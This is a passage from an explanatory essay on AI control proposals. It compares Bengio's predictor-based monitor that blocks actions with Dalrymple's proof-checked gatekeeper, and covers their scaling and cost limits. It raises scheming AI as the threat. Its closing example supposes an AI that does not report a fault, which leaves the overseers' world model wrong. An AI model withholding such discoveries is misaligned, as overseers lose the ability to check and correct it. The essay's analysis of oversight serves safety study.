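The critic thinks that if developers had a predictor as capable as the AI and good reason to trust it, scheming would no longer be a serious threat, because the predictor could monitor the AI. Bengio's near-term plan similarly uses the predictor's estimates to block actions, without needing a formal proof about each one.

A proof could still cover every action that a policy might take, including those nobody has seen, whereas a monitor gives an estimate for one action at a time. But the verifier must be able to analyse the model. Supporters of Dalrymple's plan reported that the best methods could handle networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. Despite this rapid progress, the most capable AI systems are far larger. It is also much harder to prove that a network's forecasts of the world are right than to prove a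 simple property of its output.

Needing a world model as capable as the AI therefore doesn't rule out checking a powerful AI, but it removes much of the gatekeeper's appeal. Dalrymple wanted a world model that people could read and proofs that a simple program could check. At that level of capability, only neural networks are likely to predict well enough, and it is hard to tell what they represent and whether to believe them. Developers already have this problem with the AI under review. A separate predictor may make the problem easier, because its training never rewards it for changing the world, but it doesn't remove it.

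Matching the AI would also be expensive, and developers would have to do it again whenever the AI improved. Bengio told Wiblin that LawZero, the organisation he founded to build the Scientist AI, had raised about $35 million, while a version on the scale of the leading models would cost billions. He expects to reuse most existing techniques and data, and he thinks the result might even be more capable. Wiblin doubted this because the leading companies would probably be investing more in the idea if it were true. Bengio replied that they were too absorbed in competing with one another to try a different approach.

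People may do better by using a capable AI to improve a readable model without trying to make the model as capable as the AI. If the hospital's AI reports that the burner control jams after eight minutes, engineers can test the control and add the jam to the world model. The gatekeeper then no longer relies on the AI's report. This works for any discovery that people can confirm independently. But if the AI doesn't report the jam, the model stays wrong, and even an expert who reads every line may not notice the omission.
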